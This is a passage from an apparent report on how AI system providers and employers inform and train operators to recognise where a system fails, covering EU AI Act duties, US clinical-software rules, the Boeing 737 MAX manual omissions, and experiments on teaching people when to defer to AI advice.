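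Together, the three articles cover much of what an operator needs. The hiring manager from the earlier example could expect her employer to receive accuracy figures and a warning about poor sound, and to give her the authority to ignore a score. But the instructions have to be comprehensible to the deployer, which here is her employer, and a company's lawyers and technicians may understand a document that its hiring managers don't. None of the three articles expressly requires the employer to give her the instructions or a shorter version of them.

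Article 13 also focuses on known or foreseeable circumstances. It doesn't specifically require the provider to list untested conditions, or to mark which claims are measurements and which are guesses. A provider could describe every known weakness of the interview software without mentioning that none of the 1,000 earlier applicants had sought a job in nursing. A careful reader might infer this from the description of the training data, if the provider thought it appropriate to include one.

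A provider may not have the information either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hypothetical hiring system that uses another company's language model to read applications and rank applicants. The firm that builds the hiring system must comply with the high-risk rules, but it depends on the language model's maker for technical facts, which the maker may keep secret. Punzi and colleagues warn that this also weakens the employer's oversight. The best response for a provider in this position is to run its own tests of the whole hiring system and report the results, since the manager wouldn't learn much from the language model's general scores about how it ranks her applicants.

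AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder still to describe in advance. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes systems with clear limits and fairly stable risks. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in the company's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An accuracy figure measured in Anthropic's offices would have misled the newspaper's staff. Useful instructions for such an agent might limit what it can spend and list the decisions that need a person's approval, which works even when nobody can predict the next mistake.

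For now these duties lie in the future. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force on 27 July, six days earlier, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date from which Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
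|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The second date has exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service carried as *Artificial Intelligence*, machinery no longer comes directly under the Act. To avoid duplication, the Commission can also limit the Act's application where another product law, such as the one on medical devices, already has similar requirements for AI. A hospital buying a sepsis model in 2028 may therefore have to look in medical device law for rules on what its vendor must disclose.

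### US rules for clinical software

American rules have come closer to giving clinicians a model card. In December 2023, the federal office that certifies electronic health record software finalised the HTI-1 rule. It gave developers of certified software until January 2025 to let users see 31 "source attributes", in plain language, for any predictive model they supplied. These included the model's intended use, uses to avoid, known risks, input data and results from testing elsewhere. Under such a rule, a nurse could find out how well a model had performed without joining a vendor's Teams meeting.

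Nurses who have access to the information may not read it, and a list of 31 items is closer to instructions for use than to a one-page label. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these model-card requirements, in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A hospital that wants the information would do well to require it in the purchase contract, because that requirement would still apply if the certification rules changed.

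A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The FDA revised its guidance on these exemptions in January 2026. The condition gives vendors a reason to explain their software only if they want the exemption. Even then, an explanation of how a recommendation arose may leave out where the software tends to be wrong.

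### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manual

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case of a maker not passing on what it knew. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation that followed written rules, so Boeing didn't have the trouble that developers of learned systems have in finding out what their product does.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

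*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the US House transportation committee in 2020 after an 18-month investigation, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. But Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. It later let MCAS move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and made it work at lower speeds. In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

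The committee also described Boeing's financial reasons for keeping the MAX similar to earlier 737s. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft. It didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

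On 29 October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, soon after it left Jakarta. The pilots faced a shaking control column and conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The captain repeatedly used the switches on his control column to raise the nose, and each time MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. After he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the absence of MCAS from manuals and training among the causes, along with poor maintenance and poor coordination between the pilots.

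Boeing had expected pilots to treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, which they already had a checklist for. The checklist worked when someone recognised the fault. A day earlier, another crew had met the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, and pilots had learned to expect a runaway stabiliser to keep moving. In a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assumptions, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would cause. Boeing knew enough to write a complete manual entry: a faulty sensor as the condition, repeated nose-down movement as the sign, and the order in which to correct the nose and switch off the motor.

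After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use those switches, and Boeing described MCAS to the airlines. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS again, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew switched off the motor but then couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand, which is very hard to do at high speed. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The notices sent between the two crashes did not require pilots to practise the failure in a simulator. The FAA made that practice compulsory when it let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

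## Teaching operators where a particular system fails

Operators who never get a written warning, or who forget it, have to work out a system's weaknesses by watching what it does. A lesson is worth giving only if they learn more from it than from watching.

### What people work out unaided

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment in which Bos and colleagues asked people to predict how well an image classifier would do. The participants did not get better at this over several trials, and they tended to assume that the classifier worked something like their own eyes and brain.

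In the follow-up, 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label each of 60 pictures as being about baseball. After each prediction, they saw the classifier's answer. It was right on 14 pictures in every set of 20, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. People who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0 in the first set, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. Even after 40 rounds of feedback, their theories about the classifier lowered their average score.

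From the second set onwards, half of the participants also saw the four pictures that were most similar to the target according to the classifier's internal features. Their average rose to 14.3 in the last set, barely better than if they had assumed that the classifier was always right. The extra pictures also made them worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy at this fell from 98.9% to about 93%, while the other participants stayed at about 98%. The effect may have been larger than normal because Glasgow and colleagues had chosen targets whose similar pictures often belonged to the other category. Still, operators need their own judgement to overrule a system, and showing them which pictures the system treats as similar can apparently weaken that judgement.

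Seeing errors also changes how much people use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

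The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. For someone indifferent to risk, a fair bid is 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations. Participants had good reason to bid less because they now had to write their own requests, but as errors increased, their expectations fell much less than the tool's success rate did.

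In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies had found that people think a model less accurate when it fails at something easy, and the researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. The researchers suggest that people's reactions depend on whether the errors fall where they expected (alignment) and how certain they are about where the errors fall (clarity). People rely on a calculator, for example, because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. The two patterns of error in the experiment were about equally clear, which may explain the similar bids. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a lesson could make even a strange pattern of failures manageable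 by making it clear.

The researchers compared average bids across all the new diagrams, so the results don't show whether people had learned where the tool failed. Someone who had learned that it failed on complex diagrams would bid a lot for simple ones and little for complex ones, and her average might look ordinary. Operators need to be able to treat cases differently in this way, and the lessons below are meant to teach them how.

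### Choosing the examples

A developer with thousands of test cases can show an operator only a few of them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose these cases using a simple model of how the operator learns. In this model, she either defers to the system by accepting its answer or gives her own.

Before any lesson she has a prior, which is a rule of thumb such as deferring whenever she feels unsure. Each example she studies adds a local rule about when to defer, which she applies to any case that is similar enough. Let *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) be the similarity between a new case *z* and a taught example *z*ᵢ, and let *γ*ᵢ be the level of similarity she requires before she applies that example's rule. Her decision is then:

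- if *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > *γ*ᵢ for at least one taught example, take a vote among all such examples, giving more weight to the more similar ones;
- otherwise, follow the prior.

Suppose an operator has learned not to defer to the system on a question about a soccer player. If her threshold for treating other questions as similar is low, she would distrust the system about every sport, while a high threshold might limit her distrust to soccer. The lesson therefore has to teach her how widely to apply each example, as well as how to respond to it.

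To choose the examples, the developer needs a set of cases with known answers, the system's record on them, and an estimate of how often the operator gets such cases right. For each case, the better decision is to defer if the system is at least as likely to be right as she is. A program first counts the errors that the modelled operator would make with only her prior. It then tries each case as an example, with each possible threshold, and rejects any whose neighbourhood contains too many cases where the opposite decision is better. It keeps the example that removes the most errors, recounts the errors, and chooses the next example in the same way. A second example of the same weakness would remove few additional errors, so the program tends to choose an example of a different weakness.

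This procedure is called greedy because it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, if every case in each neighbourhood calls for the same decision, it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reduction in errors that the best possible set of the same size would achieve. The guarantee applies to the modelled operator, and a real operator may judge different cases to be alike. The baseball pictures showed how much a classifier's measure of similarity can differ from a person's.

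The developer also needs to know the operator's weaknesses. In one set of simulations, learners who had studied 30 examples were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with perfect decisions about when to defer. The gap was 6.9 points when the program had no information about the learners' prior, but 13.5 when it had none about which cases they were likely to get wrong. A hospital that wants to teach nurses when to overrule a sepsis score should therefore find out which patients the nurses themselves misjudge.

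### Learning the rule and using it

Each chosen example becomes a short lesson in four stages. The operator first answers the question herself. She then sees the right answer, the system's answer and the advice on whether to defer. Next, she compares two more cases, one just inside the example's neighbourhood and one just outside it, where the advice is different. At this stage she also reads a list of words typical of the neighbourhood. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words.

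Mozannar and colleagues tried this with crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The boundary between its successes and failures was much clearer than a trained system's would be. Fifty workers studied nine examples, each from a different topic. For each of 15 new questions, they then either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let the AI answer, without first seeing its answer.

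Half of the 50 workers wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second group, which studied examples chosen by an older method, 14 of 50 got the lessons right. That group also didn't see the contrasting cases, so the better choice of examples may not fully explain the difference.

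The taught workers averaged 58.2% on the test, and a third group, who had no lesson, averaged 57.6%. But the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison is weak evidence of the lesson's value. Taught workers who had written accurate rules scored 62.8%, while the other taught workers scored 53.5%. The rules may have helped, or more careful workers may have done better at both writing rules and taking the test.

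Even the workers who wrote accurate rules didn't use them well. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would have scored about 47% on them. Workers with accurate rules scored 53% on the questions they left to the AI, although they could reread their rules on the screen. If they had applied the rules perfectly, they would have scored close to 100% on the topics they had studied. They knew which topics the AI was weak on, but they either failed to recognise those topics in new questions or left the questions to the AI anyway.

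### What a lesson is worth

An invented example shows how much there is to gain. A system handles 1,000 cases. It gets 95% of 900 cases right, but only 40% of the other 100, its weak region. The operator, working alone, gets 80% right in both groups.

| What the operator does | Correct among the 900 | Correct among the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Always defers | 855 | 40 | 895 |
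| Defers only outside the weak region | 855 | 80 | 935 |

If half of the operators learn the rule and the rest always defer, the average is 915. If those who learn the rule recognise only half of the weak cases, it falls to 905.

A rule for when to overrule the system can be too broad and still help. Overruling the system gains an average of 0.4 correct answers per case in the weak region and loses 0.15 per case elsewhere. An operator who overrules it on all 100 weak cases can therefore also overrule it on up to 266 cases that it handles well and still get more answers right than someone who always defers. A rule that covers only half of the weak region gains 20 correct answers instead of 40.

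The lesson helps much less if the operator struggles with the same cases as the system. If she were right on only 53% of cases in the weak region, the lesson would add 13 correct answers, and at 40% it would add none. Her employer would then do better to train her in the task itself or send those cases to someone else.

### Letting software describe the weak regions

Because half of the workers had failed to describe the regions correctly, the next version of the method, presented in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), generated the descriptions automatically. The researchers first recorded how people performed without the AI and when they chose to rely on it. A program then searched for groups of similar cases in which people would have done better by relying on the AI either more or less. Each group had to be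 neither very small nor very large, and most of its cases had to call for the same decision about whether to rely on the AI.

A language model wrote a description of each group from a sample of cases inside and outside it. The program then searched for counterexamples, namely the case outside the group that best fitted the description and the case inside that fitted it worst. The language model used these to revise its description. One group consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention things that aren't there. After the program found a picture of a busy city street at night, the language model added that the road was uncongested.

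The lessons also became easier. An operator still tried an example and got feedback, but she also read the description of the group, the recommended decision, and how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. She could look through more of the pictures, and at the end she repeated any lesson she got wrong.

People used this method to learn when to trust a real object detector that looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. Working alone, people were right 78.5% of the time, and the detector was right 79% of the time. Using the detector without the lessons did not help people, who were then right 77.2% of the time. Those who used it after the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, 5.4 percentage points more than those who used it without them, and made roughly a quarter fewer errors. The improvement was narrowly statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons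 (*p* = 0.042).

Everyone in the experiment, including those without lessons, had read a card giving the detector's overall accuracy and its accuracy in particular conditions, such as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 90% for those with more than five. The 5.4-point gain is more impressive because it was measured against people who already had a written description of the detector's strengths and weaknesses.

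The evidence that the new descriptions caused the gain is weaker. Another group received no descriptions but practised with feedback on examples from regions that an older method had found, and was right 80.4% of the time. This group did not do statistically significantly better than people who had no lessons, but the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

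The same method made no difference when people answered multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. People working alone answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and the model alone answered 72.9% correctly. People using the model got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons failed here because the model was so much better than the people, and because it already gave explanations. In some of these, the model wrote that the question lacked necessary information, which gave people a reason not to trust the answer.

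The experiment didn't test either reason, but both are plausible. Operators who don't know a subject gain little from learning that the model is weak in it, as in the version of the 1,000-case example where the operator struggles with the same cases as the system. A lesson also adds little if the output already contains a warning. Before preparing lessons, a developer can check whether operators do better than the system where it is weak, and whether they already notice its mistakes.

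### Tutorials written by people

Both of these methods need a large set of test cases, which an employer that buys a system may not have. Mueller, Klein and Hoffman's cognitive tutorials are lessons that people write by hand to give learners a general understanding of an AI system. They can include worked problems, expert solutions, exercises in finding faults, and cheat sheets.

In a doctoral thesis, *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) developed one type of cognitive tutorial and tested it on students. The learner first reads a one-page card with an "if … then" rule about the system, pictures of cases that do and don't follow it, and an indication of how often the rule holds. She then predicts what the system will do in practice cases. After each one, she learns whether she was right and how the rule applies.

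Linja began with a simple program that reads handwritten digits. One rule was that a zero whose loop isn't closed is often read as a six, which happened to 78 of 100 such zeros. The test used digits that the program got right about half the time, and students predicted how it would read each one. These are the average scores from two of the experiments, with a dash where an experiment didn't include that type of training:

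| Training | Third experiment | Fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% |
| Examples of right and wrong readings, with no rule | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 92% | 91% |

Practice alone worked nearly as well as the full tutorial, partly because the feedback explained the rule each time. A written rule helped more than examples, which fits the trouble many of the crowd workers had turning examples into rules.

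The scores are probably higher than an operator could expect at work. In the previous experiment, the full tutorial raised scores by only eight percentage points, from 65% to 73%. Linja then removed duplicate digits and those to which more than one rule might apply, and the gain grew to 19 points. This made the rules easier to teach and test, but operators still face ambiguous cases in their work.

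The last experiment used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a driver must supervise. The rules came from its users rather than from Tesla. Linja and colleagues had collected 273 statements about unexpected behaviour from drivers' social media posts in the first six weeks after Tesla extended access to the system in October 2021. One rule was that the car will probably drive down the middle of a residential street without lane markings. Another was about its timid driving at junctions.

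Forty-seven students, all licensed drivers, each learned two of four rules. They then watched 12 video clips, three for each rule. Each clip froze at a critical moment, and the students wrote down what they thought would happen next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on those they hadn't. This is good evidence that people can learn in less than an hour to predict some of a complicated system's failures, using material that its maker did not supply, but it doesn't show that they would take the wheel in time.

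Social media posts show that a failure happens but not how often, because nobody counts the uneventful trips. Linja therefore replaced percentages with a green, yellow or red traffic light, which combined how likely a failure was with how dangerous it was. A driver can't tell from a yellow light whether to expect something frequent and harmless or something rare and serious, so separate symbols for likelihood and danger would be better.

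### How it works or how to use it

The lessons so far cover where a system fails, but developers often prefer to teach how it works. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In a music-recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people whose understanding improved most got more of the songs they wanted. In a writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

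The writing-assistant result isn't very secure. The longer lesson seemed to help in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions its viewers accepted contained an error, compared with 22% for those who learned only how to use the assistant. The difference reversed in the main experiment. People in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so the extra errors don't mean that the longer lesson left its viewers unaware of the problem. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant made them trust it too much. These people also rated it easier to use, which may support that explanation, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

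The planted errors were unrelated to how the assistant normally works, so the experiment could test only whether knowing how it works makes people more watchful, and apparently it doesn't. People who knew how the recommender chose songs could work out which feedback to give it, and they soon heard the results.

Rismani and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it in unsafe situations than drivers who know only how to operate it. Adaptive cruise control is conventional automation that brakes according to written rules, so a driver who knows the rules can work out some of the situations in which it won't brake. Operators of a learned system can benefit in the same way only where developers have found a cause that predicts particular failures.

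Linja's rule about unmarked streets comes with a possible cause, which is that the car may treat the kerbs as the edges of its lane. A driver who knows of this possibility could also expect trouble where snow covers the markings, which the rule doesn't mention. But the cause is a guess based on the system's behaviour, so her expectation about snow is a guess too, and the tutorial should label it as one. The lesson can leave out facts about a system's workings that don't predict any failure, such as how many suggestions a writing assistant generates before it filters them.

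None of these experiments compared a lesson about where a system fails with a lesson about how the same system works. Until someone does, the safest choice seems to be a short rule about a failure, followed by the cause if the developers know it.

### Failures outside the lesson

The model behind the 2021 method assumes that an operator who meets a case unlike any she has studied follows her prior, so the lesson makes no difference. The limited evidence is consistent with this. Two of the 11 topics in the Wikipedia experiment did not appear in the nine lessons. On those topics, taught workers scored 70.9% and untaught workers 72.9%, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure. The method that looks for weak regions has the same limit, because it can find them only in the cases that developers have collected.

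Linja's Tesla experiment can't show whether learning about some kinds of failure makes students better or worse at predicting others. Every student faced two kinds of failure they hadn't studied, but their scores on those were the baseline for measuring the effect of the training. If the training had changed those scores, the baseline would have shifted undetected. Comparison with an untrained group would have revealed the shift.

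Suppose that, in the 1,000-case example, a new kind of case replaces 100 of the 900 easy ones, and the system gets only 40% of the new cases right. An operator who has learned the original rule keeps deferring on the new cases and gets 880 right in total. Always deferring would get 840 right, so the lesson still adds 40 correct answers, but none of them are on the new cases. If she had decided the new cases herself, she would have got 920 right in total.

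A lesson could help with such cases by teaching her to decide alone whenever a case resembles nothing in the lesson. For every 100 unfamiliar cases, she would get 40 more right if the system handles them as badly as those in its weak region, but 15 fewer if it handles them as well as ordinary ones. Deciding alone therefore improves her results overall if the system handles more than about 27% of the unfamiliar cases that badly. Developers can't know that share in advance, but they can tell her which kinds of case they tested, so that she doesn't waste effort on cases that are unfamiliar only to her.

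She would still miss cases that look ordinary to her but are new to the system. One way to make her more alert to them is to have her practise on a failure the lesson didn't cover. Linja's students were surprised when the test showed them failures they hadn't studied, and realised their knowledge had gaps. Their average trust in the car, on the questionnaire's scale, was 3.07 before the training, 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. The experiment did not measure whether the surprise made them better at spotting new failures or only more suspicious of everything the car did.

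## General AI courses compared with practice on a system's failures

Linja's students spent their lesson on the failures of one car. Workplace training in AI is often much broader, and covers what AI is, how to write a good prompt and why people should check the answers. Employers like general courses because they apply to every system the workplace uses and need nothing from the developers. But because a general course isn't about any one system, it can teach a nurse that AI makes mistakes but not that Epic's sepsis score is unreliable until the blood count arrives.

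### The EU's literacy duty

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, to address their staff's "AI literacy". Unlike the duties for high-risk systems, this one is already in force, but an amendment has weakened it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, sets out both versions. Organisations originally had to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. Since the amendment of 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development" of it, and they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual.

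According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, an employer must still consider the risks of the particular systems it uses, so a purely general course may not be enough. But the law prescribes no standard course or certificate, and an employer can comply even if some of its staff never learn to spot a mistake. The regulator advises keeping records anyway, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. In answers published in 2025, before the amendment, the European Commission warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

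Interface proposes matching training to the job. Everyone would learn which systems the organisation uses and what can go wrong. People who need AI for their work would also learn the limits and failure modes of their own systems, and people who oversee high-risk systems would learn to recognise malfunctions and know when to intervene. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts would probably need this last kind of training, which no general course can provide.

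The think tank Interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. Most validated tests of AI literacy were written for students and the general public. Interface therefore advises against certificates until someone develops a good measure for workplaces, because a certificate might otherwise show only attendance.

### Physicians with twenty hours of training

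Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran two randomised trials in Pakistan with physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on large language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Both trials used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. Physicians who could consult a large language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

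On average, then, these physicians would have done better to copy the model's answer. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model had missed. To beat the model overall, the physicians needed to recognize those cases, and twenty hours of training on language models in general had not taught them to do that well enough.

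The trial's abstract concludes that the results underscore "the critical need for AI education". That conclusion is understandable given an earlier American trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians a language model, although the model scored higher by itself. One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it. The Pakistani physicians had learned how, and they gained 27.5 points after statistical adjustment.

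However, the two trials differed in much more than training. Without the model, the American physicians scored about 74% and the Pakistani physicians 42.6%, so the Americans had far less room to improve. The Pakistani trial also used a newer model. Everyone in that trial had taken the course, so it measured how much access to the model helps trained physicians and cannot isolate the effect of the course.

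The second trial has the same limitation but provides more information about errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians six cases, with GPT-4o's recommendations available for each. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

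Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

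A 20-hour course in critical evaluation evidently doesn't make physicians immune to plausible errors, though it may have protected them to some extent. To find out, the researchers would have had to give the course to a random half of the physicians and then plant errors for some people in each half. If the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points, compared with 14 for trained physicians, the course would have prevented a 6-point loss. If untrained physicians also lost 14 points, the course would have given no protection against this kind of mistake. A later trial of accuracy cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited only AI-trained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped either.

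### A prompting lesson for consultants

One well-known experiment did vary the training, and the people who got it did worse. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023) describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to prompt it.

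On 18 tasks that GPT-4 was good at, such as coming up with product ideas and writing about them, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. The researchers also chose a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to advise on a company's brand strategy by combining figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed something important in the interviews.

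Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the results for each group:

| Consultants' condition | Correct answers on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% |

The published abstract gives the loss as 19%, which matches the gap in percentage points between the consultants without AI and the average of the two groups with it. As a proportion of the 84.5%, the loss is closer to 23%.

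A lesson in prompting helps people get more out of a model, but the consultants couldn't learn from it that GPT-4 would get this task wrong. The overview may also have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 more, which could explain why those who had it lost an extra ten points. On the 18 other tasks, relying on GPT-4 was right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the two kinds of task looked about equally hard to the consultants, who couldn't see the difference even though they were working in their own field.

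The researchers picked this case because GPT-4 failed on it, so these figures don't estimate how much harm GPT-4 did to consulting work in general. Current models are much stronger and might well solve it, so a course that used it today as an example of AI's limits could lead people to underestimate current models.

Using a model for longer doesn't necessarily improve the user's own judgement either. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, describes a later experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4. But when they later answered questions without it, they did no better than colleagues who had relied on the usual web sources. Someone who hasn't learned the subject has little knowledge to check the model's next answer against.

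### Practising on cruise control's failures

People can also learn about a system's failures by experiencing them. Trattner cites research by Bahner and colleagues (2008) in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them. Several studies of drivers and adaptive cruise control have looked at this kind of learning in more detail. Adaptive cruise control is conventional automation that holds a set speed and slows the car for a vehicle ahead.

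Gaspar and colleagues put 78 experienced drivers in a simulator for *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). Everyone learned how to switch the system on and adjust it. Half also got detailed information about its limits and how it behaves in various situations. On a test before the drive, the drivers who got this information scored 93% and the others 66%.

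During the drive, the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car that had drifted towards the side of its lane. The detailed group was more likely than the basic group to switch the system off for the motorcycle, but the two groups were about equally likely to do so for the work zone and the drifting car. In all three situations, drivers in the detailed group who switched it off did so sooner and stayed further from the hazard. The basic group had more collisions, though there were few overall.

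The researchers sorted drivers into the groups partly by their answers to a screening questionnaire about their experience and understanding of adaptive cruise control, though. In its summary, the foundation credits "a modest amount of information" with the large difference between the groups, but some of that difference may have existed before the lesson. One result suggests that the detailed group weren't simply quicker to react. The two groups took equally long to switch the system off when it started braking for a slow car. The detailed group was faster only when the system missed the hazard, as one would expect if knowing its limits made the difference.

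For *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023), a study of advanced driver assistance systems, Pradhan and colleagues randomly assigned 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control to two groups. Each person had four simulator sessions about a week apart, with five events in each. One group met only routine events, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. After one session, drivers who had met rare events understood the system as well as the other group did after four.

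If that holds up, drivers can learn as much from five well-chosen events as from twenty ordinary ones. The study had only 16 drivers, so a few quick learners in one group could have produced much of the gap. The researchers also measured understanding with a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that these drivers would have reacted faster. The study is still the most direct evidence here that trainers should stage rare failures rather than wait for them to occur.

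### What owners learn by themselves

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested their understanding of it six times over six months. Among the 37 who completed the study, the average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores on what the system did started at 89.5% and ended at 87.8%, while scores on its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%. Drivers' confidence rose more than either, from 70.6% to 84.1%.

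The researchers then divided the owners into four groups by their final score and confidence:

| Owners at six months | Number | Final score | Final confidence | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and confident | 10 | 90.5% | 93.6% | +15.2 |
| Knowledgeable but unsure | 8 | 87.5% | 75.0% | +25.0 |
| Confident but often wrong | 12 | 67.0% | 89.8% | −3.6 |
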